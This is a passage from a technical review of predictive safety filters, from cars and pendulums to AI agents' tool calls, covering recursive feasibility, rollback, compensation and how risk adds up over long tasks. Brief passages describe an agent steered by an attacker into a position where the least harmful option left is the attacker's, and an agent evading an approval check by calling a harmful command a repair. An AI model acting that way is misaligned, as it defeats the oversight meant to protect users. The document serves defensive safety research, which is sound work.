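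The experimenters computed the model and a 98 percent tube from 30 seconds of driving data. The tube reduced the nominal path's permitted distance from the centre line to 0.87 metres, and the highest planned acceleration from 2 to 0.44 metres per second squared.

The filter kept the car on the road in all of the first 30 attempts, whereas the car left the road in many of them without it. The filter also intervened much less by the end. A 98 percent requirement would allow an average of 36 of the 1,800 steps in those attempts to fall outside the limits, so the tube was probably wider than necessary. The test conditions were also favorable, because the same simulator produced the model's data and the road on which the car drove.

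Over 100 repetitions of the experiment, the filtered controller learned slightly more slowly and ended up slightly worse on average. Altering some actions makes the system's response more complicated and so harder to learn. Wabersich and colleagues suggest adding to the learner's objective a penalty for each correction, so that it learns to propose actions that pass the filter unchanged. Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, combine a penalty for unsafe behaviour with a chance-constrained MPC guide. They prove that under this penalty the best controller can also be safe without the guide, and illustrate the method on a simulated quadrotor.

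The filter can also become less strict with experience. More data narrows the tube, and earlier plans enlarge the terminal set. In a linear system with convex limits, a safe plan also exists from any weighted average of states in earlier safe plans, so the filter can add these averages to the terminal set.

### Why a short forecast can be enough

The filter's forecast only has to reach the terminal set, because the terminal control law keeps the system safe after that. If a stationary car counts as safe, the forecast has to cover only the time the car needs to stop. At 20 metres per second that is about four seconds, regardless of the trip's length. Planning a smooth and quick ride requires a longer forecast, but the driver does that planning.

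The terminal set also makes a filter whose forecast is too short overly cautious instead of unsafe. In the example with the wall, a filter that only checked for a crash within two seconds would approve a speed from which the car could no longer stop. If the plan also had to end at a standstill, the filter would find no two-second plan for a car travelling at 20 metres per second and would refuse the proposal even on an empty road.

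A filter may need a longer forecast to let a car finish its task than to keep it safe. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated automatic parking with a slow car that could stop within a single step of 0.1 seconds. With a one-second forecast, a standard filter prevented every collision in 50 runs on an open layout, but the car never reached a parking space. With a two-second forecast, it parked in all 50 runs, again without a collision.

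The same experiment shows a weakness of staying close to the proposal. The learned controller produced four weighted candidate paths, one to each parking space, and the standard filter followed the highest-weighted path as closely as it safely could. When a wall blocked that side, the car did not reach a space in any of 50 runs, even with the longer forecast. In a typical run, it stopped safely near the wall and stayed there.

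Jun and Joa's alternative uses all four candidates. It treats them as a mixture of Gaussian distributions and chooses the safe path with the highest probability density under that mixture:

minimise −log Σ_m α_m N(path; μ_m, Σ_m)

where α_m is the weight of candidate m, μ_m is its path and Σ_m describes how much the path may vary. With the wall in place, this filter reached a space in 48 of 50 runs with the short forecast and in all 50 with the longer one, without any collisions. Filtering the four candidates separately and picking the best result reached none, and took about three times as long to compute. The new filter has no terminal set, however, so it cannot guarantee that a permitted path will exist at the next step.

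### Nonlinear systems

A linear model with a bounded error poorly describes a system that behaves very differently in different states. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) therefore uses a nonlinear model with unknown parameters estimated from data. Its filter has the same objective and also plans a path to a terminal set, but it adds a confidence constraint that keeps every step of the plan where the estimated model error is small enough.

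The safety requirement is stronger than in the linear scheme, because it is joint over all time:

Pr(all limits hold at every step) ≥ p_S

This is possible because the system has no random noise. The only uncertainty is about fixed parameters, so a model that is accurate enough stays accurate enough for the whole run.

The margins grow along the forecast, since errors accumulate. At step i the filter shrinks each limit by a fraction

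ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ)

where ε sets the size of the first margin and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a controller could correct a deviation. With the values from the paper's experiment, ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits shrink by 2 percent at the first step and by 38 percent at the twentieth.

If the filter can't find a plan of full length, it looks for one a step shorter, then two steps shorter, until the system reaches the terminal set. Such a shorter plan exists because the remaining steps of the last successful plan form one. With an uncertain model, the proof also requires that some controller could steer the system back toward the planned path, but nobody has to build it.

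The experiment required a motor to swing a pendulum from hanging straight down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without passing 185 degrees. The motor was too weak to lift it in one swing. The terminal set contained only slow movement near the bottom, so the filter approved a push only if it had a plan to bring the pendulum back down within 20 steps. The pendulum reached the top after eight attempts, 30 seconds in total, without breaking any limits, whereas the same learning method broke them when run without the filter.

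The theorem supports this result less than it may seem to, because it shows that every choice of margin tolerates some model error but gives no practical figure for how much. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the margins for the pendulum by running simulations.

### Filters for neural-network models

Neural networks can learn how complicated systems behave from large amounts of data, but they also make confident predictions about situations not covered by that data. This is a particular problem for a filter because its optimiser searches for any plan that appears to satisfy the limits, and may find one that looks safe only because the model is wrong.

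Frauenknecht and colleagues address this with a filter called UPSi, which uses five networks trained on the same task to predict the next state and the amount of noise. Their predictions agree where data is plentiful, so the remaining uncertainty is mostly noise, but diverge where data is scarce. UPSi calculates the share of total variance that comes from noise and requires it to stay above a threshold (0.7 or 0.9 in the experiments) throughout the plan. The permitted region grows as the system gathers data.

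The full method assumes bounded noise and calculates regions that contain every possible outcome, provided that the networks are unbiased and do not underestimate the noise wherever they agree. The experimenters simulated 100,000 trajectories on Cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and the predicted regions contained them. They then ran a simplified version on three learning tasks, alongside XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses several networks but doesn't restrict plans to regions where the networks agree.

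| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Steps without a solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Probability level of UPSi's tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| UPSi's computing time per step | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi broke fewer safety limits during learning than XMPSC, especially on Cartpole and the drone, and the controllers performed about as well as unfiltered ones. But the tested version lost the formal guarantee because it omitted the feedback term and checked the networks' agreement only along the nominal path. The tube for the drone had a probability level of only 40 percent, so the evidence for safety there was the measured results rather than a calculated risk. Computing times of 10 seconds or more are also too long for a flying drone, though they might be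 acceptable for an agent that waits minutes for a program to finish.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search at run time by training the filter in advance. For each state, a network draws a boundary through the space of actions, w·a ≥ b, where w is a direction of length 1 and b a threshold. Actions on one side pass, and the filter moves the others to the nearest point on the boundary:

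a = a_L + max(0, b − w·a_L) w

if that point lies within the actuators' range. The network learns where to draw the boundary through trial and error inside a learned model. It earns a reward for each step that stays both safe and within the region the model knows well, and a large penalty for leaving that region. A small extra cost for strict boundaries discourages it from blocking everything.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on a harder version of Cartpole and on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 numbers in its state and six in each action. The method reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with the other methods. Each of the ten Cartpole runs had at most one failure. The method performed at least as well as the other safety methods, but worse than a method without any safety mechanism. On Walker the controller soon stopped improving, which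 they attribute to the difficulty of expanding the known region when the state has many dimensions. The trained filter doesn't produce a backup plan that anyone could check before an action runs.

Finding the nearest safe action can be slow when each action has many components, so *FAITH* (2026) trains a network to output the corrected action directly. These corrections are safe only to the extent that the training succeeded.

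For robots that see through cameras, researchers use a world model, a learned model that predicts what an action will do to the environment. The filter then estimates safety from the model's internal summary of the scene. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that this kind of filter can accept an action that leads to failure, because the filter is also learned from data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that errors in the world model can carry over into the safety score. It proposes tracking the errors in recent predictions, using them to set a range, and scoring each situation by the worst case in that range. A filter for AI agents would probably need a learned model too.

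### What a tool call lacks

The basic approval rule needs only a set of safe states and a backup controller, not distances. The set could just as well be a list of conditions on files and permissions. Most of the machinery that makes the rule practical for cars and pendulums, however, relies on numbers:

- The objective needs a distance between actions. Archiving a folder seems closer to deleting it than emailing it does, but someone would have to define that ordering by hand.
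- The safety margins need a distance from the limit, which a ban on sharing customer records lacks.
- The feedback term corrects a deviation in proportion to its size. An agent that has sent an email to the wrong person can't steer partway back.
- The model error has to fit inside a bounded region around the prediction. If a script deletes live files when the model predicted a clean-up of test files, the error has no obvious size.
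- The optimiser usually improves a plan through small changes to its inputs. Changing one character of a file path can select a completely different folder.
- The method for enlarging the terminal set averages states from earlier plans, and the average of two file systems is not a file system.

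## Will the filter always have a permitted action at the next step?

If no plan satisfies a predictive safety filter's limits, the filter has no action to approve and no backup plan that passes. Control engineers therefore want recursive feasibility, which means that if the filter's problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. The standard proof fails when the noise has no upper bound, and engineers disagree about how to repair it. For AI agents, the main difficulty is finding states in which it is safe to stop.

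### Reusing the old plan

Suppose the filter has found inputs v₀, v₁, …, v_{N−1} that take the nominal state through z₀, z₁, …, z_N. All of these states and inputs satisfy the tightened limits, and z_N lies in the terminal safe set Z_f. The system then carries out v₀. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, construct a valid plan for the next step as follows:

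1. Drop v₀, which the system has already used.
2. Keep v₁ to v_{N−1}. They lead from z₁ to z_N through states that have already passed the check.
3. Append the input K z_N, which the terminal control law prescribes at z_N. It takes the nominal state to (A + BK)z_N.
4. By the definition of the terminal set, this last input respects the input limits and the new end state is again in Z_f.

The plan v₁, …, v_{N−1}, K z_N therefore satisfies every constraint. The same argument applies at each later step, so if the filter has a solution at the start, it will always have a permitted plan, though it may find a better one. The second step of the construction also requires each margin to be tied to a fixed time in the run. For example, the margin for the fifth second must be the same whether the filter calculates it at the start or one second before.

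Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 65 metres from a wall. A five-second plan could be to hold that speed for one second and then brake at 5 metres per second squared for four, which would stop the car after 60 metres. One second later, the four seconds of braking remain, and the filter adds a second of standing still.

### Where unbounded noise breaks the proof

The proof assumes that the next forecast starts from z₁, the state that the old plan predicted. If the filter starts from the measured state instead, a gust may have moved the system somewhere that the old plan does not cover. When the noise is bounded, engineers can make the margins wide enough for the worst gust, but no finite margin covers every possible gust when the noise is Gaussian.

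Suppose a small vehicle is driving alongside a wall. At every step, a gust shifts it sideways with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and it can steer at most 20 cm away from the wall. The filter allows a 1 percent chance of touching the wall at each step, so the planned distance one step ahead must be at least 23.3 cm. A vehicle less than 3.3 cm from the wall cannot get that far away in one step, so the filter has no permitted action, even if the vehicle has not touched the wall. If the planned distance is exactly 23.3 cm, the next gust has a 2.3 percent chance of leaving the filter without a permitted action, more than twice the chance of touching the wall.

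If the sensors show a distance of 2 cm, steering the full 20 cm away would leave a 1.4 percent chance of touching the wall at the next step. No action is safer, so every action exceeds the 1 percent limit and the filter has to refuse them all.

### Four repairs

Probabilistic resolvability, a weaker form of recursive feasibility, requires that if the problem has a solution now, it will have solutions at future steps with at least a stated probability. It is compatible with joint chance constraints, and the problem stays convex under moderate conditions. In the example, planning for 34 cm from the wall instead of 23 would cut the chance of getting stuck at the next step from 2.3 to 0.1 percent. But if the steps were independent, a vehicle that kept to the wider margin for 1,000 steps would still have about a 63 percent chance of getting stuck at least once. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene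 (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object that a probability is not enough because a controller needs a solvable problem at every step. The designer still has to supply a backup for when the problem has no solution.

Hewing and colleagues' own repair, called indirect feedback, is the one in Wabersich and colleagues' filter, which checks the limits on the predicted state z₁ and uses the measured state x only in the objective and the feedback term. The proof then holds however large the gusts are, and at every step k

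Pr(x(k) is within the limits | x(0)) ≥ p

The weakness is that the probability is conditioned on x(0), the state at the start of the run, so it averages over everything that could have happened since. Suppose the vehicle's feedback corrects half of each deviation, and the driver wants to stay as close to the wall as possible. When the vehicle is 2 cm from the wall, the filter would steer only 13 cm away, which leaves a 6 percent chance of touching the wall at the next step. The average chance over all possible first gusts is still 1 percent, because most gusts leave the vehicle in a much safer position.

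Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint*, let the optimiser choose a starting state between the predicted and measured ones:

z₀ = (1 − λ)z₁ + λx, with λ between 0 and 1

Setting λ to 0 gives indirect feedback, so the proof still works, while setting it to 1 starts from the measurement. In a simulated inventory problem, this reduced the average cost to 82 percent of a simple linear controller's, compared with 83 percent for indirect feedback. Both stayed within the limit about 83 percent of the time, above the required 81 percent.

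The guarantee for interpolation needs stronger assumptions. The noise must be independent, with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, and the margins must be symmetric. In a test with one-sided margins, the method exceeded its allowed probability of violating the constraint. After a lucky gust, the controller starts from the measured state and uses the extra room to move closer to the constraint boundary. After an unlucky one, it can keep the old prediction, so the lucky gusts no longer offset the unlucky ones. Köhler and Zeilinger point out that several published proofs for controllers that switch between the two starting states do not account for this effect.

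Fiacchini and colleagues always start from the measured state and relax the limits when no plan can meet them. Their controller multiplies the permitted ranges of states and inputs by factors γ_x and γ_u, both at least 1, and adds a penalty to the objective:

η · max(γ_x − 1, γ_u − 1)

In the experiments η was 100,000, which heavily penalized any relaxation of the limits. A solution always exists, because the factors can grow as large as necessary. For the vehicle at 2 cm, moving the limit by 1.3 cm would be enough to approve the full 20 cm retreat. Under certain conditions on the system, the expected values of the factors return to 1 over time. The drawback is that the probability guarantee applies to the relaxed limit rather than the original one, which may be a physical wall.

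Simulations by Fiacchini and colleagues also show a problem with actuators that have a hard limit on their input at each step. The system started at a corner of its permitted region, and the first plan gave it at least a 99 percent chance of being inside the planner's state limits by the third step. In all 1,000 runs it was still outside at the third and fourth steps, because the plan included later inputs that exceeded the hard limit. They acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover systems with hard input limits, but most machines have them.

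### The flat-tyre argument

Fiacchini and colleagues argue against planning from a state that the system is not in. A very low chance of a puncture at the start of a trip is useless to a driver who now has a flat tyre to fix. In the same way, a probability calculated at the start of a run is of little use when the sensors show the vehicle 2 cm from the wall. Fiacchini and colleagues also consider the methods they criticise inconsistent, because those methods would reject this position at the start of a run but accept it later by planning as if the vehicle were somewhere else.

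Defenders of indirect feedback can reply that it delivers what many operators ask for. If an operator wants the vehicle to touch the wall in no more than 1 percent of steps, the method achieves that across all runs, including the unlucky ones. Enforcing the 1 percent limit from every measured state is stricter, and Hewing and colleagues warn that this often leads to excessive caution or to problems without a solution. With indirect feedback, the vehicle still responds to the puncture, because the measurement affects the steering. Hewing and colleagues also describe a version with a soft constraint, which keeps the original guarantee and adds a penalty if the forecast from the measured state crosses the tightened limits.

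These methods were tested on a system that had to keep its speed below a limit with at least 80 percent probability at each step. The tests ran 1,000 simulations with a correct model, then repeated them with an actuator only a fifth as strong as the model assumed.

| Controller | Highest violation rate, correct model | Highest violation rate, weak actuator | Average cost, weak actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
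| Measurement does not affect the plan | 10.3% | 21.7% | 130 |
| Indirect feedback | 8.0% | 19.8% | 91 |
| Starts from the measured state when possible | 6.9% | 11.0% | 146 |
| Indirect feedback with soft constraint | not reported | 11.3% | 117 |

With the weak actuator, plain indirect feedback barely kept violations within the permitted 20 percent. Adding the soft constraint reduced them almost to the level of the controller that starts from the measured state, at a lower cost. A real puncture is more like the weak actuator than a rare gust, because the car no longer handles as the model predicts. The measurements are then the only evidence that something is wrong, so they should affect the filter's safety check. The soft constraint allows this while keeping the guarantee that holds when the model is right.

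Fiacchini and colleagues' comparison does not settle the dispute. Near the edge of the region where a plan exists, their controller had an average cost of 8,584, against 11,085 for one that uses the old prediction whenever the measured state allows no plan. Well inside the region, the two costs were almost equal. The comparison did not include indirect feedback with a soft constraint, or interpolation.

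In *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, Knaup and Tsiotras (2024) observe that all existing proofs for unbounded noise relax either the starting state or the safety limits. They criticise earlier methods for discarding the latest measurement, but their own proof also starts from the predicted mean and covariance.

### When an agent can neither continue nor stop

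A filter for software can also reuse its old plan. Suppose the filter approves a tool call only if a fallback would lead from every forecast result to a safe stopping point. At the next step, the agent can either carry on or use the fallback. The argument fails if the call has a result the forecast left out, just as it fails for the vehicle after a large gust.

Indirect feedback would work poorly here. Nothing returns a real file system to its predicted state, so a filter that checked only the prediction might approve edits to a file that someone had since deleted. Relaxing the limits is more practical. An operator could rank the rules by importance, and the filter could choose the action that breaks the least important one. But unlike a gust of wind, an agent following an attacker's instructions could deliberately create a situation in which the least harmful option left is the one the attacker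 wants.

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to a new database, and the filter forbids it from deleting customer data or locking customers out for more than five minutes. The agent copies half of the accounts, then connects the shop to the new database, so the other half of the customers can't log in. Copying the remaining accounts would take two hours, switching back would lose the orders placed since the change, and stopping would leave those customers locked out. The filter would have to refuse all three, although each earlier action looked reasonable. With a terminal condition, it would have refused to connect the shop until the copy was complete or the agent had a tested way to transfer new orders back to the old database.

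An open database transaction can cause a smaller version of the same problem. A transaction groups several changes so that they take effect together or not at all, and it may lock the affected records until it finishes. If an agent pauses halfway and waits overnight for approval, other programs that need those records may have to wait too.

Some safety instructions are nevertheless written as if stopping were harmless. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tests a prompt that tells an agent it must quit if it can't rule out negative consequences for any possible next action. Quitting is a sensible fallback for an agent that has only read files, but it has negative consequences for the half-moved shop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a broader standard that requires operators to be able to reverse an agent's actions as well as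 stop them.

### Snapshots and shadow copies

Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state, is the simplest way back to a safe stopping point. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes one after every tool call. On nine system administration tasks, this added 1 percent to the running time, compared with 20 percent for full snapshots. A filter could therefore have a recent restore point before each action with little added running time, as long as the action's effects stay inside the agent's own environment.

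*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that delays the effects of the agent's actions instead. The system makes file changes in a shadow copy and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It then checks the whole task together and either releases everything or discards it. Until the release, it can always discard the work as a fallback.

Chen and colleagues tested the rollback in 15 trials covering five prepared failures. It took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could resume correctly every time. Restoring the files with Git, a standard version control tool, left a median of 73 differences, and no task could resume. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials. In a separate test of 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent carried out the forbidden action every time, while Cordon stopped it in time in every case. Average task time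 rose from 26 to 31 seconds when a user approved every request. Chen and colleagues wrote the test cases themselves, and the protection covers only effects that the system can observe. An outbox also can't help when a task depends on the reply to a message, because the agent has to send the message before it can continue.

Restoring a snapshot can erase later work when several people or agents share the same files. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, let an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the snapshot erased the later edit in all eight cases. Merging the versions preserved it in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

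In their tests of Git, once a colleague had added a commit (a saved set of changes), the standard command for undoing the agent's commit removed the colleague's from the branch and left the agent's in place. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) treats this kind of problem as an open research question, since cancelling one agent's task must not undo another's work.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. A filter would have to check these conditions before approving the action, because the only copy of the earlier state might already be gone by the time something went wrong.

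If a rollback also erases what the agent has learned, the agent may make the same mistake again. The method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore returns the agent to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's long-term memory but does not try to reverse effects on outside services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found rollback of any kind in only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, and ways to reverse external effects in even fewer.

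### Compensating transactions

When a system can't restore an earlier state, it may be able to cancel the effect with another action, which database researchers call a compensating transaction. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel, then finds that it can't get a car. Their software logs every tool call and pairs each action with its opposite, such as booking and cancelling a flight. If retries and alternatives fail, it works backwards through the log, reversing each action before the ones it depended on. On complex problems, this method was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in speed and token use than recovery methods in which a language model plans the repair.

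If the software finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which would be dangerous in a safety filter. For example, no action reverses sending an email, so the software would treat an email tool as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat unrecognised calls as irreversible.

A filter must also check that the compensation will work before it approves the original action. *POLAR* (2026) presents a guard that, before an action runs, looks for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse it. However, the tested version checks that sequence against the current state, without fully simulating the state that the action would produce. The resulting state matters most for recursive feasibility, because the agent may be able to cancel a booking now but not after changing the name on it.

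In *Mnemosyne* (2026), recovery actions go through the same approval check as any other action, so an agent can't bypass the check by labeling a harmful command a repair. But the check could also block the fallback when the agent needs it, unless the filter has already tested the fallback against the same rules.

Many reversible actions can be undone only in part or only before a deadline. Some cloud services might let an agent delete a server but not get back the money it paid. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services specify how to undo each call and how long the agent has to do so. If a call relies on several services, the earliest deadline applies. A hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday provides a fallback only until Friday. Before then, the filter must either cancel the booking or determine that keeping it is acceptable. A terminal safe set has to stay safe indefinitely,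 so a temporary right to cancel isn't enough by itself.

### Handing over to a person

Handing a problem to a person works as a fallback only if the system can safely wait for an answer, as it can with a draft email but not with the half-moved shop. This fallback also requires that nothing happens during the wait, and *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports that several independently designed agent frameworks fail to ensure this. In most cases, the agent should roll back to a stable state before asking for help.

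The person also needs to know what the agent has already done. If an agent crashes after a bank accepts a payment but before the agent records the result, the person can't tell from its log whether the payment went through. Retrying could pay the bill twice, and giving up could leave it unpaid. *Nexus* (2026) recreates this by stopping an agent at that point in a six-stage task. Attaching a unique key to each request can solve the problem, because the outside service can then recognise a repeat and return the original receipt. Without such a key, it is safer to pause and let someone check. Chen and colleagues' system also pauses for someone to check if it crashes partway through a command, because it can't determine how much of the command ran.

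### Payments and sent messages

Before an agent sends a payment, its fallback is to discard the draft. Once the bank has paid the wrong account, the agent can only ask for the money back, and someone else decides whether to return it. Similarly, deleting a sent message doesn't make the recipient forget what they read. In both cases, a single tool call takes the agent out of the set of states from which it can undo its mistakes.

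The result may still be safe, since a correct payment to a supplier needs no reversal and the agent can stop afterwards without harm. But the filter has to assess whether the payment is correct before it goes out. If one in 1,000 similar payments has a wrong account number, sending it uses 0.1 percentage points of the risk budget, and no later action can recover them. If the agent instead makes a mistaken edit to a file with a reliable backup, usually the only loss is the time it takes to restore the file.

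Irreversible tools are common. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 as irreversible and only 31 as fully restorable. These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, also with AI suggestions, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than labelled. The figures also count tools rather than how often agents use them, so the share of irreversible changes may be low for an agent that edits code and high for one that answers customers' emails.

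*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorisation for every action that the system can't compensate for. *Revisable by Design* (2026) suggests giving each task a reversibility score between 0 and 1 before it starts. But a score for the whole task doesn't show when the irreversible steps occur, and their order affects how long the agent can still back out. If a trip needs both a refundable hotel and a non-refundable flight, the agent should book the hotel first, because it can still cancel the hotel if it can't get the flight.

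## How far ahead must the filter look, and how does risk add up over a long task?

A safety filter's forecast has to reach a state where the system can safely stop. The filter makes a new forecast at every step and allows each one the same probability of failure, so looking further ahead does not by itself limit the risk of the whole task. To keep the total risk low, the filter also needs a limit for the entire task that counts the risk already taken.

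### Harm after the forecast ends

Horizon truncation is the error a filter makes by ignoring everything after the last step of its forecast. A later forecast may reveal the harm, but perhaps too late to avoid it, as with the car that could no longer stop before the wall. With software, there may be no later forecast. Suppose an agent schedules a script to run at midnight and delete old log files from a folder that also holds live customer records. A filter that forecasts the next five tool calls predicts no deletion, because the agent will make all five that afternoon. The agent finishes at four o'clock, the filter shuts down with it, and the script deletes the customer records eight hours later.

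A terminal safe set covers the time beyond the forecast, because a known fallback keeps the system safe when it starts from any state in the set. In the scheme by Wabersich and colleagues, the tube alone provides the required probability only up to the end of the planning horizon, and the terminal set extends it to all later times. For an agent, a state could count as safe only if the filter has checked the effects of every remaining scheduled job and open transaction. The filter would then have to examine the midnight script before approving it.

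The forecast therefore needs to extend to the point where the agent can safely stop. An agent drafting a letter can discard the draft at any time, so forecasting one or two calls is enough. An agent that takes a shop offline to move its database needs a forecast that extends until the shop is back online. That could be forty calls away, and language models' forecasts become less accurate over longer horizons.

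A terminal set can still carry some risk. A drone hovering in gusty wind may have only a tiny chance of hitting something each second, but if it hovers for long enough it will almost certainly do so. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) warns against confusing a guarantee for each moment with one for a whole mission. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* gives the condition for keeping the total risk below ε when a task has no end:

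Σ_t Pr(the first failure happens at step t) ≤ ε

The sum can stay below ε only if the probabilities shrink fast enough. For example, a risk of 0.5 percent at the first step that halves at every later step never adds up to more than 1 percent. An agent that has finished, with nothing left pending, satisfies the condition because its later risk is zero. The condition fails for an agent that answers email indefinitely at a constant risk per message, because the sum keeps growing.

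### A fresh allowance at every step

Suppose a filter limits the risk of each forecast to 1 percent, and at every step the system takes that full risk in the action it carries out. After 500 steps, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or 99.3 percent. The filter has enforced its limit correctly every time.

The true figure can be far lower, because the 1 percent covers the whole forecast and the system carries out only the first step of each plan before the filter replaces the rest. The total therefore depends on how much of each forecast's risk falls in its first step.

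| Risk in the step carried out | Chance of at least one failure in 500 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% (all of the forecast's risk) | 99.3% |
| 0.1% (an even split over ten steps) | 39.4% |
| 0.001% (almost all the risk comes later) | 0.5% |

Risk in the later steps disappears only if the system can still avoid it. A boat in open water can turn away from a rock ten steps ahead on its planned route. If the only route leads through a narrow channel, the risk gets closer with each step, and the boat eventually takes that risk.

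A guarantee for a single forecast doesn't establish how risk adds up over a long task. A theorem in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) bounds the probability of a violation if the controller were to follow one plan over the whole horizon, but a controller that replans at every step doesn't do that. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) extends its guarantee to repeated planning by adding up the risks of all the forecasts. If each forecast has a 5 percent limit, the sum reaches 100 percent after 20 forecasts. This method can greatly overstate the risk because it also counts steps that the controller later replaces. In that paper's simulations, a robot arm inserted objects into a partly filled slot with an 82 percent success rate and no contact violations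 when the controller was highly risk-averse.

### A limit for the whole mission

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, put the limit on the entire task instead. For a mission of N steps, they require

Pr(s₁, s₂, …, s_N are all safe | s₀, π) ≥ S

Here s₀ is the starting state, π is the rule that chooses the actions, and S is the required mission-wide probability of safety. A joint chance constraint on a forecast has the same form but covers only the forecast's horizon. In a later paper, Wang and Gros avoid the word "joint" because other researchers use it variously for constraints on a single step, a forecast or a whole mission.

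One way to meet the mission-wide requirement is to set a strict limit for each step. If every step is safe with probability at least s, the chance of failure at any one step is at most 1 − s. By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one failure in the mission is then at most N(1 − s). That must be no greater than 1 − S:

N(1 − s) ≤ 1 − S

s ≥ (N − 1 + S)/N

For S = 0.99 and N = 100, this gives s ≥ 99.99/100 = 0.9999. A 1 percent risk for the whole mission allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step over 100 steps, or 1 in 50,000 per step over 500 steps, and limits this tight can block a lot of useful work.

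*DiffCVaR* (2026) uses a slightly looser formula. If the risk at each of K steps, given that nothing has failed so far, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/K), then the total risk is at most ε. The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability is conditional on no earlier failure. For a total of 1 percent over 100 steps, the limit per step only rises from 0.01 to 0.01005 percent.

Wang and Gros object to per-step limits mainly because adding up the per-step risks overstates the total when failures at different steps are correlated. For example, an agent that has misread its instructions may make the same mistake in every call, so a 1 percent chance of misreading them could add only 1 percentage point to the risk of the whole task. The risk does grow with each payment if each one carries a separate 1 percent chance of a typing error.

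### Keeping a running account

A plan that meets the mission-wide limit at the start may not meet it from every state it reaches later. Suppose a boat's plan has a 1 percent chance of failure. Halfway through, in 90 percent of runs, the sea is calm and the remaining risk is 0.1 percent. In the other 10 percent, the sea is rough and the remaining risk is 9.1 percent. If no run has failed yet, the average is still 1 percent:

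0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%

Wang and Gros prove that the remaining probability of safety stays constant on average, counting runs that have already failed as zero. A filter that required a 99 percent probability of safety from every state might find no permitted plan in the rough sea. If it accepted the 9.1 percent risk there but allowed a fresh 1 percent in the calm sea, the average risk would rise to 1.81 percent. To keep the average at 1 percent, the risk in the calm sea has to stay below 1 percent.

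Their scheme does this by comparing each new plan with the old one:

1. At step k, estimate the probability that the old plan would stay safe from the current state to the end of the mission.
2. Multiply it by a discount factor γ_k, which is at most 1.
3. Accept a new plan only if its own probability of staying safe is at least that high.
4. Carry out the first action and repeat.

The old plan always passes this test, so a permitted plan always exists. If the first plan has a probability of safety of at least S₀, the whole mission is safe with probability at least

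S₀ × γ₁ × γ₂ × … × γ_{N−1}

A factor of 1 means that the new plan can't be less safe than the old one, while a factor of 0.99 lets it give up 1 percent of the remaining safety for better performance. The designer chooses the factors so that the product of S₀ and all the factors equals S. The same argument works if the filter chooses them during the mission, provided that this product never falls below S. If one step doesn't use its allowed reduction in safety, a later step could then use it.

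Wang and Gros tested the scheme on a simulated linear system with 11 steps, S₀ = 0.98 and ten factors of 0.99. These values guarantee a success rate of at least 88.6 percent, but 99.88 percent of 100,000 simulated missions succeeded. Wang and Gros attribute the difference to their cautious method of replacing the probability constraint with sampled disturbances. For a 99 percent requirement with ten inputs left to choose, this method needs almost 4,800 samples. If each sample were a future of ten language-model calls at 0.6 seconds each, simulating them one after another would take about eight hours.

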